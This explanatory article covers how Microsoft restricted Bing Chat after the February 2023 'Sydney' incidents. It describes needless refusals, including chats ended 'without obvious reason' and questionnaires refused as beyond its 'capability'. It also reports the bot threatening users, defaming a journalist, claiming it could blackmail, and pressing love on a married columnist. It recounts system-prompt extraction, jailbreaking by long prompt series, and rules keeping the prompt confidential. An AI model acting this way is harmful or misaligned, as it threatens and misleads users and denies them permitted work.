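# Microsoft's restrictions on Bing Chat after the Sydney episode, and the complaint that the assistant was lobotomized

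## Bing Chat and the hostile conversations of February 2023

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. It ran web searches and answered in ordinary sentences, and could write poems, recipes or computer code. It used a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot was Sydney. Within days of the launch, some testers were publishing chats in which the bot called itself Sydney and insulted them, threatened them or said it loved them.

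Around 17 February, Microsoft capped each conversation at five exchanges and stopped the bot from discussing itself. Many users then said that the company had "lobotomized" the assistant, meaning that it had lost its character and much of its usefulness. Some safety researchers complained instead that the model had needed more training before release. The debate since then has been about what the restrictions changed in the assistant and whether a narrower fix was possible.

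### How Bing Chat produced a reply

Bing Chat ran on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a given text will continue. In February 2023 Microsoft called it only a next-generation model, and the press had to guess which one. *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, an Associated Press story carried by NBC DFW, identified the model as GPT-3.5. Microsoft later confirmed that it was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released in February. Lokmat Times reported that OpenAI had warned against launching GPT-4 in a chatbot too early.

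Such a model keeps no record of the user, so Microsoft's software assembled a new block of text for the model to continue each time it replied. The block began with the metaprompt, Microsoft's term for the hidden instructions sent with every conversation (more often called a system prompt), followed by the recent conversation and the user's new message. The model could also write up to three search queries for each message. Bing ran them, and the results were added to the block.

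A turn is one user message and the bot's reply. A session is one continuous conversation in which the model can read the earlier turns. When the user starts a new session, the model can no longer read the old turns and begins again from the metaprompt.

The bot based each reply partly on its own earlier replies, so a sulky answer at turn six could lead to another at turn seven. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, had the impression that the latest answer had the most influence. When the bot had just delivered search results, it was much more likely to drop the Sydney character and go back to being Bing.

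A company can also put classifiers around a model. These are separate models that only label text, for instance as acceptable or abusive, and the software can use the label to block a message or withdraw a reply. Testers seem to have seen one working in the first week. Thompson saw the bot write several paragraphs on how it might take revenge on a user, but the text vanished before he could take a screenshot. The Associated Press saw a toxic answer disappear within seconds, replaced by a "fun fact" about the full name of Cap'n Crunch, a cereal mascot. One would expect replies to disappear like this if a classifier was checking them as they appeared on the screen.

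Metaprompts and classifiers leave the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains an existing model further and changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a kind of fine-tuning in which people rate the model's answers and the training rewards answers like those they rated highly. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT this way. In *Bing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wondered whether Microsoft had skipped this step, because it was trying to control so much of the bot's conduct through plain written rules in the metaprompt. He was guessing from outside the company, but the guess was reasonable at the time, since ChatGPT had been public since the end of November and had produced nothing like the range of strange screenshots that Bing produced in a few days.

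### From the launch to Kevin Roose's column

At the launch event, Microsoft's executives spoke at length about the layers of oversight and safeguards they had built around the technology (Fortune, 2023). The company then let people in gradually from a waitlist. According to O'Brien (2023), more than a million people tried the preview in its first two weeks, and Microsoft said that most of them responded positively. The hostile chats are good evidence of what the bot could produce, but they come from people who chose to publish them, so they provide almost no evidence of how often it did so.

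Bing Chat's first embarrassments were factual errors. Dmitri Brereton checked the answers in Microsoft's launch demonstration and found that the bot had made up many of the figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts. It had also given a rival's earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00. News outlets reported errors like these, and the bot found the reports through web search.

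Meanwhile, users had got the bot to reveal its metaprompt. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, did so on 8 February. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did the same a day later and posted the text on Twitter. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that it was genuine. The metaprompt used the name Sydney for the model in nearly every line and included a rule against disclosing that name. Its other rules required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and required the model to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people. The model also had to refuse requests to see or change its rules, on the grounds that they were "confidential and permanent".

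The quarrel that made the bot notorious took place on 12 February. A Reddit user asked where *Avatar* was showing, meaning the sequel, *The Way of Water*. The bot answered that the film was not out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022. The metaprompt placed the model's knowledge cutoff sometime in 2021, which explains the mistake. The user then asked for the date, and the bot correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that 2022 was therefore in the past, the bot resolved the contradiction by taking back the correct date and declaring that the year was 2022.

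The bot then denied each correction more firmly. When the user said their phone showed 2023, it suggested the phone might have a virus. It told the user they were "wasting my time and yours" and had "not been a good user". Finally, it told them they could apologise, drop the argument or start a new conversation "with a better attitude", and provided clickable buttons for the first two. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, asked Microsoft about this exchange on 14 February. A spokesperson replied that the company expected mistakes during a preview and needed users' feedback to find them.

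Another Reddit user asked the bot whether it remembered their last session. It claimed that it did, but produced an empty box. When the user asked how this felt, the bot wrote that it was "sad and scared". The user explained that Microsoft had designed it to forget, and it asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Willison warned against reading this as an existential crisis. He described the bot as a language model that predicted the next words and had been trained on too much bad science fiction.

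On 14 February, von Hagen asked the bot for its honest opinion of him and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. The bot searched the web for his name, found his tweets about the metaprompt and described him as a potential threat. "My rules are more important than not harming you," it wrote, but said it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". It also threatened to report him to the authorities.

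In that reply, von Hagen's university and his tweets came from the search. The metaprompt supplied the phrase "confidential and permanent" and a list of what the bot would do with a harmful request, which the bot repeated nearly word for word. The menace was the only part found in neither source, and it did not appear every time. When Thompson raised the same subject in his own session, the bot answered that the tweets did not bother it, that von Hagen seemed friendly, and that it would not retaliate. Thompson also found that copying other people's messages never seemed to reproduce their results.

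The Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien had a more hostile conversation on 15 February. The bot complained about earlier coverage of its mistakes, denied having made them and threatened to expose O'Brien for spreading falsehoods. It then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, called him ugly, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a 1990s murder. O'Brien knew that the software did not think or feel, but he said in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) that he was "deeply unsettled". In a blog post that Wednesday, Microsoft referred to a "style we didn't intend". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was disingenuous to treat the problem as a matter of tone when the bot defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

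The conversation that reached the most people appeared in the *New York Times* on 16 February. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, had talked with the bot for two hours, and the transcript was printed with his column. *'I want to be alive 😈'* (Pringle, 2023) reports that Roose first asked what the bot would like to see and what caused it stress. He then asked whether it had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the repressed, hidden part of a person. The bot answered that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. It listed destructive acts that such a self might commit, including hacking websites and deleting data, and then accused Roose of manipulating it. Later it told him, as a secret, that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose replied that he was happily married. "You're married, but you're not happy," the bot wrote, and it kept returning to the subject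 when he tried to change it.

On the same day, Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording of another threat from the bot. TIME reported that the bot wrote, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you," before the messages disappeared. Lazar said on Twitter that the exchange was about what the bot had told Roose.

The bot had no visible means of doing any of this. It could search the web and write text, and according to the metaprompt its action was "limited to the chat box". It could do harm through the effect of its text on readers and through false claims about real people such as O'Brien.

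Some of the chats may not be genuine, since anyone can fake a screenshot. The *Washington Post* said in *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, published in The Day, that it could not independently verify some of them, including the argument about *Avatar*. Willison thought the Reddit chats were genuine because they were consistent with everything else that was coming out. The chats reported by O'Brien and Roose are better supported, because both journalists had the conversations themselves and published them under their own names.

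### The complaint from India in November 2022

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But a user in India named Deepa Gupta had already reported them on Microsoft's support forum. Gupta's complaint, titled "This AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving", appeared on 23 November 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT and eleven weeks before the launch of Bing Chat.

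Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, retold the exchange. The bot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta spoke of reporting it, the bot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned screenshots, it called the idea a "futile and desperate attempt". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, picked out another passage, in which the bot described itself as "perfect and superior" and beyond any feedback. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble the February chats, and Gupta posted them too early to have imitated those chats.

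A Microsoft spokesperson said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun to test in India in late 2020. Public tests inside Bing followed in a small number of countries in 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023). The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* placed the tests of November 2022 in India and Indonesia. The chatbot tested in the last months of 2022 may have been closer to the February 2023 product than the phrase "earlier models" suggests, because, according to later reporting, Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 in the Indian chatbot that winter.

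Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, ran the Bing effort. On 19 February he wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, Matsakis (2023) contrasted this claim with the forum posts, including Gupta's and one from another user who had written that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

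Parakhin was probably sincere the first time. The customer service representative who answered on the forum could not tell what the post was about and asked whether it concerned Bing at all. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, suspected that the thread was too strange for anyone to pass on to their superiors. That would help excuse Parakhin, but it would also make the tests less reliable, because a year without complaints is weak evidence about a chatbot if the complaints that do arrive reach someone who has never heard of it. Scott's remark is still true in a narrow sense, because Gupta's chat came from a public trial and not from a laboratory, but the trial had turned up the problem and Microsoft launched without knowing about it. Matsakis thought that executives could be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but that their surprise was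 harder to excuse, because in 2016 Microsoft had had to withdraw Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, in under 24 hours after users provoked it into racist and sexist messages.

### Short chats and long ones

In its blog post of 15 February, Microsoft said the trouble arose in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". This is right for some of the best-known cases. Roose's chat lasted two hours, as did one in which Thompson coaxed the bot into inventing a malicious counterpart of itself called Venom. Thompson said he had to learn how to bring Sydney out, and had to start again whenever a session got stuck.

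Parakhin told Willison that when a user wrote very rude or strange things for several turns, the model could lose track of who said what, and then "it starts predicting what user would say next instead of replying". This explanation fits how the system worked. The model continued a conversation as a single document with two speakers, so if most of the recent lines were abusive, another abusive line was likely to follow. Each hostile reply became part of that document and made the next one more likely. Fewer turns would leave less room for abusive text to build up.

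The *Avatar* quarrel is harder to explain. The published exchange runs to about a dozen turns, fewer than Microsoft's fifteen, and Bing starts scolding the user well before the end. The user was not rude either, and only kept insisting on the right year.

Other chats went wrong almost at once. Bing threatened von Hagen in reply to a single question. This was very likely the first turn of the session, because the answer opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the metaprompt reserved for the beginning of a conversation. In another chat, the bot said it was "sad and scared" about its memory within four turns and asked "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" within five. The Associated Press found that the bot became defensive after "just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes. The bot ended a conversation with a *Washington Post* reporter after the reporter called it Sydney.

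In each of these conversations, the user had asked about the bot itself: its rules, memory, errors or name. Accumulated rudeness cannot explain the hostility. From the start, the metaprompt gave the model a secret name and rules it was supposed to keep confidential, and a web search could add news stories and tweets about people who had exposed them. A limit on turns removes neither the metaprompt nor the search results. Under the five-turn cap that Microsoft introduced a few days later, von Hagen could still have received the same threat on his first turn.

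## What Microsoft restricted and how each restriction worked

By 22 February 2023, testers could see five restrictions on Bing Chat. It ended each session after a few turns, refused to talk about itself, closed some conversations with a set message, blocked or withdrew some of its own text, and wrote shorter replies. Microsoft announced the turn limit but did not list the other changes. Evidence for those comes from testers' reports, Parakhin's remarks on Twitter, and a general guide to the chatbot's safeguards that Microsoft published in April 2023.

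Where each restriction acted in the system mostly has to be inferred. Microsoft could have implemented all five through the surrounding software, the metaprompt and the classifiers, without fine-tuning the model. The model's weights may therefore have been the same on 22 February as at launch.

### The turn limit

Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day from Friday 17 February. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post to the testers, the company said that very long sessions could confuse the model. After the fifth reply, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic. The user then clicked a broom icon beside the search box, which cleared the session.

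Software outside the model counted the turns. Clearing the session removed the earlier turns from what the model read, so the tone of the previous chat could not affect its replies. On the fifth and last turn, the model could read only four earlier ones. The quarrel about *Avatar*, which ran to about a dozen turns, would have stopped less than halfway through.

Shortly before it introduced the cap, Microsoft was planning a tool that would let users restart a conversation that was going wrong, The Register reported in *Microsoft's new AI BingBot berates users and lies* (2023). The cap forced users to restart once they reached the limit, even if the conversation was going well.

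The daily cap limited each person to ten full sessions a day and had no effect on what the model read. Microsoft could presumably enforce it because testers had to sign in with a Microsoft account. At first, ordinary searches could also use up part of the allowance. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* quotes a later promise from Microsoft that "your normal searches will no longer count against your chat totals". Willison explained that the assistant also added material to the regular search page, in a sidebar.

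Some users had bypassed the bot's safeguards with a long series of prompts. Popular Science pointed out in *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* that this would be much harder in five turns or fewer, an effect of the cap that Microsoft did not mention in its post.

Microsoft's April guide, *The new Bing* (2023), listed the turn limit as a safeguard against "conversational drift", in which replies grew repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone as a chat got longer. An edition published a year after the launch (Microsoft, 2024) kept that passage almost word for word.

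### The ban on talking about itself

On the same Friday, testers found that the bot now refused to discuss itself. The five-turn cap could do little about chats that went wrong as soon as a user raised that subject. Popular Science reported that Reddit users and others had noticed three changes: the daily limit, the session limit and a ban on discussing Bing AI itself. Willison described "aggressive filters" that ended a chat if the user encouraged Bing to talk about its own opinions or feelings.

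Microsoft did not announce this ban. According to Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You*, the company had not mentioned Sydney in any of its updates by 23 February and did not answer Gizmodo's question about what had happened to the character.

Bloomberg reporter Davey Alba recorded the ban in operation on Wednesday 22 February, and The Star reprinted the story as *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'*. Alba thanked the bot for being so cheerful and said it was good to talk to a search engine that was so eager to help. The bot replied that Alba was very welcome. Below the reply, Bing suggested several questions the user could send with a click, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?"

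Alba clicked on it, and the bot answered, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." It added that it was still learning and appreciated the user's understanding and patience. Alba then typed, "Did I say something wrong?" and got several blank replies.

When Alba asked about the bot's earlier version inside Microsoft, it responded as if it knew nothing about one. Alba then asked whether it would mind being called Sydney if they both understood that it was really Bing and the name was only pretend. The bot replied, "I'm sorry, but I have nothing to tell you about Sydney," declared the conversation over, and said goodbye.

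The turn limit cannot explain the first of these endings, because Microsoft had raised the limit to six turns the day before and the published exchange ended at the second turn. Alba had not introduced the subject of feelings either. The question came from one of Bing's own buttons, which Microsoft described in its April guide as "pre-written suggestions" that appeared after each reply. The part of the system that chose the suggestions was evidently not applying the rule that ended the chat.

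When Bloomberg published the story, a Microsoft spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that such a rule existed, but said the company had "updated the service several times" and would continue to tune its "techniques and limits". Bloomberg called the restrictions new and more severe, but Popular Science and Willison both dated the ban to around 17 February. Alba may have encountered a tighter version of the ban, or the same one other testers had faced for five days.

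Microsoft could have enforced the ban in several ways, the crudest being a filter that ended any chat containing certain words. It probably didn't use such a filter for "Sydney", since that would have ended every chat about the Australian city. Gizmodo also found a Reddit user who had written to the bot, "Please give us a sign that you're still there, Sydney." The bot took this as a request for a blog post on that theme and cheerfully wrote one, without ending the chat.

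A classifier that labelled messages asking about the bot's inner life could have done better than a word filter. The ban could instead have been an instruction in the metaprompt, which the model would apply based on its reading of each message. The second of Alba's endings looks more like the result of an instruction, because the bot's answer referred to the particular question. An instruction would also explain why the bot reacted differently to two messages that both addressed it as Sydney.

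### The leaked rules on sentience and disagreement

A later version of the metaprompt, which leaked in the spring, provides some direct evidence of an instruction. *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (Villarreal, 2023), an essay published on 10 May in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, quoted a passage that Microsoft had reportedly added to prevent the strange behaviour of February. The passage required the model to refuse to discuss itself, Bing Chat, its opinions, its rules, or "life, existence or sentience", and to refuse to argue with the user. The last and harshest rule was "When in disagreement with the user, it must stop replying and end the conversation."

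The metaprompt that leaked at launch had required the model to keep its name and rules secret. The new passage barred it from discussing whole subjects and gave it a way to exit any argument.

Microsoft's confirmation to The Verge on 14 February covered only the launch text, so the later passage is an unconfirmed leak. People obtain such texts mainly by getting the bot to repeat them, and it may leave things out or make things up. Microsoft also revised the metaprompt often, so a passage quoted in May may differ from the one in use on 17 February. In late February, Willison quoted a tweet in which Parakhin said that a "Prompt v96" was about to change the tone of voice and relax some constraints, and a version 98 followed in April.

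But it does match what testers saw that month. Alba's two endings fit the rule against discussing Bing and its opinions. The rule on disagreement fits a test published on 21 February by Parmar (2023), the editor of the news site Windows Latest, in which Bing declined to continue when the user disagreed with it in a lengthy argument. Microsoft had probably put these rules, or very similar ones, into the metaprompt by then.

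As worded, the rule on disagreement made no exception for a user who was right. In the *Avatar* chat, a model that followed the rule would not have insulted the user, but it would have ended the conversation at the first or second correction without correcting its error about the year.

### The closing message

Bing Chat's practice of ending a conversation with its own message became known as disengagement. The user then had to start a new session, whereas after a refusal the user could make a different request in the same session. The turn limit also forced users to start a new session, but they could tell in advance when they would reach it.

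The message seems to have been a fixed text. Parmar reported the same phrases about still learning and "understanding and patience" that Alba received a day later, although Parmar's test involved an argument and Alba's involved a friendly question about feelings. Parmar also described a generic reply, "let's move on to a new topic", after which users could only close the chat or start another. The turn limit may have caused some of these replies, since Bing also asked users to start a new topic after the last permitted turn.

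The bot had sometimes ended conversations before the restrictions, as it did when a *Washington Post* reporter called it Sydney. The fixed message made these endings more polite, but Alba's test suggests that very little could trigger one.

Parakhin later acknowledged that many of these endings were mistakes. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2023), he used "disengagement" in April for cases in which Bing responded that it could not continue a conversation "without obvious reason". The same month, he said that Prompt v98 would reduce both refusals and disengagement, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Upgrade v98 Rolling Out Reducing Refusals & Disengagements* (2023). If a new metaprompt could reduce disengagement, the old one probably caused at least some of it.

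The blank replies that followed Alba's closing message are harder to explain, because two different causes would have looked the same to the user. The model may have followed the leaked rule to "stop replying" by marking the end of its answer before writing a word, or it may have kept writing while the software discarded the text.

### Blocked and withdrawn replies

Bing's software was already withdrawing replies before 17 February. In one of several examples from that week, it withdrew a threat to Seth Lazar, which Lazar recorded on 16 February. The Register reported that the bot replaced the threat with an apology for not knowing how to discuss the topic and a suggestion that the user learn more about it on bing.com.

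The April guide helps explain such incidents. Microsoft wrote that its classifiers checked search queries, users' messages to the chatbot and the model's replies for potentially harmful content. Some classifiers covered all of Bing, while others were designed for features such as chat. When a classifier flagged something, the system could withhold the generated text, steer the user to a different topic or send the user to traditional search.

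These outcomes fit well with what testers saw. The message that replaced the threat to Lazar directed the user to ordinary search. A case from the spring looks like a diversion to another topic. OnMSFT's *Bing Chat is still showing its 'rude personality' even with restrictions* (2023) reports that a Reddit user asked for help with a game controller, and Bing gave instructions that ended with "I hope this helps, suckers". The remark quickly disappeared, and in its place Bing apologised and proposed a different topic. This is one user's account, but the sequence is the same as in Lazar's recording, apart from the replacement text.

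A classifier can enforce a rule when the model fails to follow it, which an instruction in the metaprompt cannot do. But it can check a reply only after the model has written some of it, so users may read or film part of a threat before the classifier flags it. The February withdrawals hid hostile replies but did not make the model less likely to write them.

It is unclear how far Microsoft changed the classifiers on 17 February. Willison's phrase "aggressive filters" suggests that they had become stricter, but an outside tester could not easily distinguish the effects of a classifier from those of an instruction in the metaprompt. Microsoft's examples of content in the guide included self-harm, violence, hateful speech and inaccurate information, but not talk about the bot's feelings. The company came closest to admitting a topic ban in its list of suggested questions for users, which included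 "Why won't Bing respond on some topics?"

Microsoft also described how it measured whether its safeguards worked. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that were likely to produce harmful content, and a second chatbot played the user in these conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts using guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those of expert linguists. Microsoft had refined the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's. It used the labels to calculate a score for how well Bing avoided harmful content. The method would have allowed a direct comparison of the chatbot before and after 17 February, but Microsoft included no scores in the guide.

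### Shorter replies

The change in length became known through Parmar's complaint that Bing would no longer write questionnaires. Before the update, it had produced them in a form that suited Google Forms, Google's survey tool, but now it replied that this was beyond its "capability".

Parmar thought Microsoft had switched off the bot's ability to write questionnaires, and asked Parakhin about it. Parakhin answered that it seemed to be "a side effect of concise responses – definitely not on purpose", and promised that the team would add it as a test case. Microsoft had evidently shortened the replies deliberately, without announcing it, and had not expected this to stop the bot from writing questionnaires.

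Parakhin did not say how Microsoft had shortened the replies. Bing declined to begin a questionnaire, whereas a length cap in the software would probably have cut it off partway through. An instruction in the metaprompt to be concise would explain the refusal better. It may have led the model to turn down a task that needed a long answer and then describe the refusal as a lack of ability.

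## Microsoft's case for the limits

Microsoft defended the turn limit in three posts to testers between 15 and 21 February 2023, and several executives added to the case in interviews and on Twitter. The company argued that the hostile replies came from a handful of very long chats, that ending chats sooner would stop them at once, and that most people would hardly notice the limit. It also promised to raise the limit as the chatbot improved. It offered no comparable defence of the ban on Bing discussing itself.

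### A rare fault and a quick remedy

Microsoft reported in its 15 February post, *Learning from our first week*, that it was testing the new Bing with people in more than 169 countries and that 71% of them had given its answers a thumbs up. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into the wrong tone. The company called this a "non-trivial scenario that requires a lot of prompting" and told testers that most of them would not run into it. Microsoft was then considering a tool to let users clear a conversation themselves, and did not mention a cap.

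Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, spoke to Kevin Roose the same day. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*, quotes him as saying that the further a user teased the bot down a "hallucinatory path", the further it got from "grounded reality". Scott added that Microsoft might try limiting the length of conversations. Microsoft introduced the five-turn cap two days later.

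Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft corporate vice president, told NPR that the disturbing chats were "literally a handful of examples" from a preview that had by then reached a million testers. According to NPR, Microsoft had not expected people to talk to a search engine for hours about personal matters. Microsoft's post of 21 February, *The new Bing and Edge*, also used the word "handful" and announced a higher limit of six turns per session and 60 chats a day. Microsoft acknowledged that many testers wanted longer chats back and wrote that it intended to restore them once it had found a responsible way to do so.

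Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the boldest version of the case on *60 Minutes* in March. In the transcript, CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, he says that the bot "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of a kind of prompting that nobody at Microsoft had anticipated, and that engineers fixed the problem in 24 hours. He compared the restrictions to slowing down on a difficult road, adding safety features and then speeding up again. The 24-hour figure is roughly right if counted from the publication of Roose's column on Thursday 16 February, but Roose had the conversation on Tuesday, and Microsoft described the problem in its own post on Wednesday.

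Microsoft needed something it could apply within days to a model that it could not quickly retrain. A counter in the software works whatever the user types, and engineers could loosen it by changing a number. The obvious alternative, taking the chatbot offline as Microsoft had done with Tay in 2016, would have taken it away from everyone who was using it without trouble. On the day of Roose's column, GeekWire's reporter, who used the new Bing every day, wrote that the 71% figure was generally consistent with his own experience. He thought that stories about strange chats, including one of his own, risked obscuring how good the product was.

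Microsoft also argued that only a public preview could have revealed the problem. Parakhin wrote on Twitter that his team did set the chatbot up to attack itself and look for faults, but that the simulated attacker was less creative than real users and "very nice by default". If Bing tended to match its user's tone, a polite simulated user would have received polite replies and missed the fault.

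That explains why the laboratory tests failed, but not why Microsoft missed the complaints from its public trial in India. Parakhin at first denied that there were any, but in a 2026 interview with the Latent Space podcast he recalled that some early users there thought people were writing the replies and complained that the chatbot was "gaslighting" them.

### Three accounts of the cause

Microsoft gave two causes in its first-week post, and Parakhin added a third. All three make long conversations riskier than short ones, but they work in different ways and apply to different chats.

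The first is that a long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, because nothing forces it to treat earlier questions as closed. Parakhin wrote that the main problem was people switching topics while the model tried to continue the previous conversation. For example, when Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, the bot gave him sensible advice and then went back to telling him that it wanted to love him. Two hours of intimate conversation were still in the text it had to continue, and the question about rakes did little to outweigh them.

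The second cause Microsoft gave was that the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. People do this too, and the text a language model learns from contains many examples, such as angry replies to angry letters. On this account the model is still replying to the user, but in the wrong manner. The longer a user keeps up a tone, the more examples of it the conversation contains. Mirroring is a good explanation for chats in which the user set out to provoke the bot, but it does not explain the bot's declarations of love to Roose, who had told it he was happily married.

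Parakhin's explanation was that the model could confuse who had said what. He called this a "tagging issue", meaning a problem with the labels that mark each line of the conversation as the user's or the bot's. In an invented example, a user asks when the local swimming pool opens, and Bing answers eight o'clock. The user replies that this is wrong and that Bing is useless. Bing apologises but repeats the time, and the user writes, "You keep lying to me and I'm sick of it." After several more rounds like this, the user types only, "Well?"

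The text the model must continue is now mostly accusations, and the next line should be Bing's. If the model follows the labels, it might write, "Let me check the pool's website again." If it loses track of them, the most likely next line is another complaint, since one of the two speakers has been complaining all along. So it writes, "You never listen, and you still haven't told me when the pool opens." The software displays this as Bing's reply, and the chatbot appears to scold the user for not answering the user's own question. The transcript now attributes that line to Bing, so even if the model reads every label correctly at the next turn, it is continuing a conversation in which Bing has been hostile.

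This is why Parakhin could tell one user that a refresh would solve the problem, and it is the best argument for a cap on conversation length that forces a refresh.

Confusion of this kind should produce some lines from the bot that make sense only if the user had written them. In the best-known quarrel, about *Avatar*, the bot kept to its own side throughout, defending its own mistaken date and insisting that it had been "a good Bing". That chat fits a simpler remark of Parakhin's, that when someone is arguing, the model will most likely continue the argument. A quarrel in the text is enough for that, even if the model keeps the two speakers distinct.

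A milder case comes closer to showing confusion. In *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions So The Model Doesn’t Get Confused*, Comeau (2023) describes repeatedly pressing the bot to break free of Microsoft's rules. It began to give every answer in the same format. When he later asked what it had learned about him, it listed a change to the iPhone 14, a phone he had never mentioned, and then claimed to have mixed him up with another user. The model had probably made up both the iPhone detail and the explanation, but the session matches Microsoft's description of a chatbot that becomes repetitive and loses track of the conversation.

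### What the usage figures show

When it announced the cap, Microsoft wrote that the "vast majority" of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Parakhin said most use was one to three turns. A spokesperson told several outlets, including Insider (2023), that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more. Prakash (2023) also reports the 90% figure in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, which Fortune published on 17 February.

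These figures mix turns and messages. Each turn contains two messages, so the five-turn cap ended a chat after ten messages. The table converts each figure on that basis.

| Point on the scale | Turns | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Most use, according to Parakhin | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 |
| The cap of 17 February | 5 | 10 |
| Upper bound for 90% of sessions | 7 | 14 |
| Length at which Microsoft reported trouble | 15 or more | 30 or more |
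| Length reached by about 1% of conversations | 25 or more | 50 or more |

The 1% figure therefore describes chats at least five times as long as the cap allowed. It doesn't show how many chats the cap would cut short, although a reader of the announcement could easily think it does. The spokesperson's figure is more useful. If 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages, about 10% had 15 or more, which is over the ten messages the cap allowed. The cap would have interrupted at least one session in ten, plus an unknown number that ended at six or seven turns. This holds even if Microsoft counted only the users' messages, because 15 of those would make 15 turns.

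By the same arithmetic, sessions of 15 or more turns, the length at which Microsoft expected trouble, made up somewhere between 1% and 10% of the total. They must have been at least as common as sessions with 50 messages and no more common than those with 15. Most of them presumably passed without insults, but if a million testers had held only one session each, at least 10,000 sessions would have reached that length.

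Counting sessions also understates how many people the cap affected. Someone who asks Bing nine quick questions in separate sessions and then spends an hour planning a holiday exceeds the limit in only one session out of ten, but may value that one most. Microsoft's phrase about people finding "the answers you're looking for" suits search, where short sessions are often successful, but finding answers is a poor measure of success for writing a story together or working through a problem. In its first-week post, Microsoft had noted that people were using the chat for "social entertainment" and had welcomed this as a use it had not fully foreseen.

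The 71% figure covers the AI-written answers in general, including the summaries beside ordinary search results. It is fair evidence that people liked the product, but it provides no information about long chats. A bot that answered nearly everyone well and threatened one user in a thousand could have scored just as highly.

Microsoft also did not explain why it chose five turns when it had reported trouble at 15. A reasonable explanation is that if hostility builds up gradually, a cap has to fall well before the point at which people notice it. Trouble also started well before 15 turns in the *Avatar* quarrel. In the published exchange, the bot told the user at about the eighth turn that they were wasting its time, and a cap of ten or twelve would not have prevented that. But if this is the reason for the strict cap, the fault was not confined to very long chats.

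### Parakhin's defence of the limit

Parakhin was franker on Twitter than Microsoft was in its posts. The writer Gwern Branwen quoted many of his tweets. When one user called the forced restarts a fix "of a sort", Parakhin answered, "Not the best way—just the fastest." He said his team had only recently discovered how conversations drifted as they grew long.

He also called the restrictions a "short-term mitigation" that Microsoft would relax once it had better protection against jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get a chatbot past its rules. He complained that people wanted to break things. So Microsoft apparently also intended the cap to hinder deliberate attacks.

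Before Microsoft first raised the limit, Parakhin asked his Twitter followers what it should be. Of the 64 people who voted, none wanted to keep 5/50, about 6% chose 6/60 and 94% wanted more. He admitted that the sample was tiny, but thought the sentiment was clear. The voters were also people who followed a Bing executive, so they were surely heavier users than most.

Parakhin answered them that longer sessions would take more computing power. To allow them safely, he wrote, Bing would have to detect when a user changed the subject, so that it could drop the old conversation. That meant running a model an extra time to compare each new message with the earlier ones. The extra run would use capacity that Microsoft needed for new testers, so people would spend longer on the waitlist. A turn counter needs almost no computing. Parakhin therefore had to choose between giving existing testers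 longer chats and admitting some of the people still waiting, which is a more serious argument than the claim that hardly anyone would notice the limits.

Topic detection, though, would have dealt with only one of the three causes, that of a model still answering an old question. A quarrel usually stays on one subject. In the *Avatar* chat the user never moved on from the date, so a topic detector would not have cleared the session.

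In the tweet about Prompt v96 that Willison quoted, Parakhin also called the new version of the metaprompt a prerequisite for raising the number of turns. Microsoft had told testers that it was improving "the model", but at least one step towards longer chats was a change to the written instructions.

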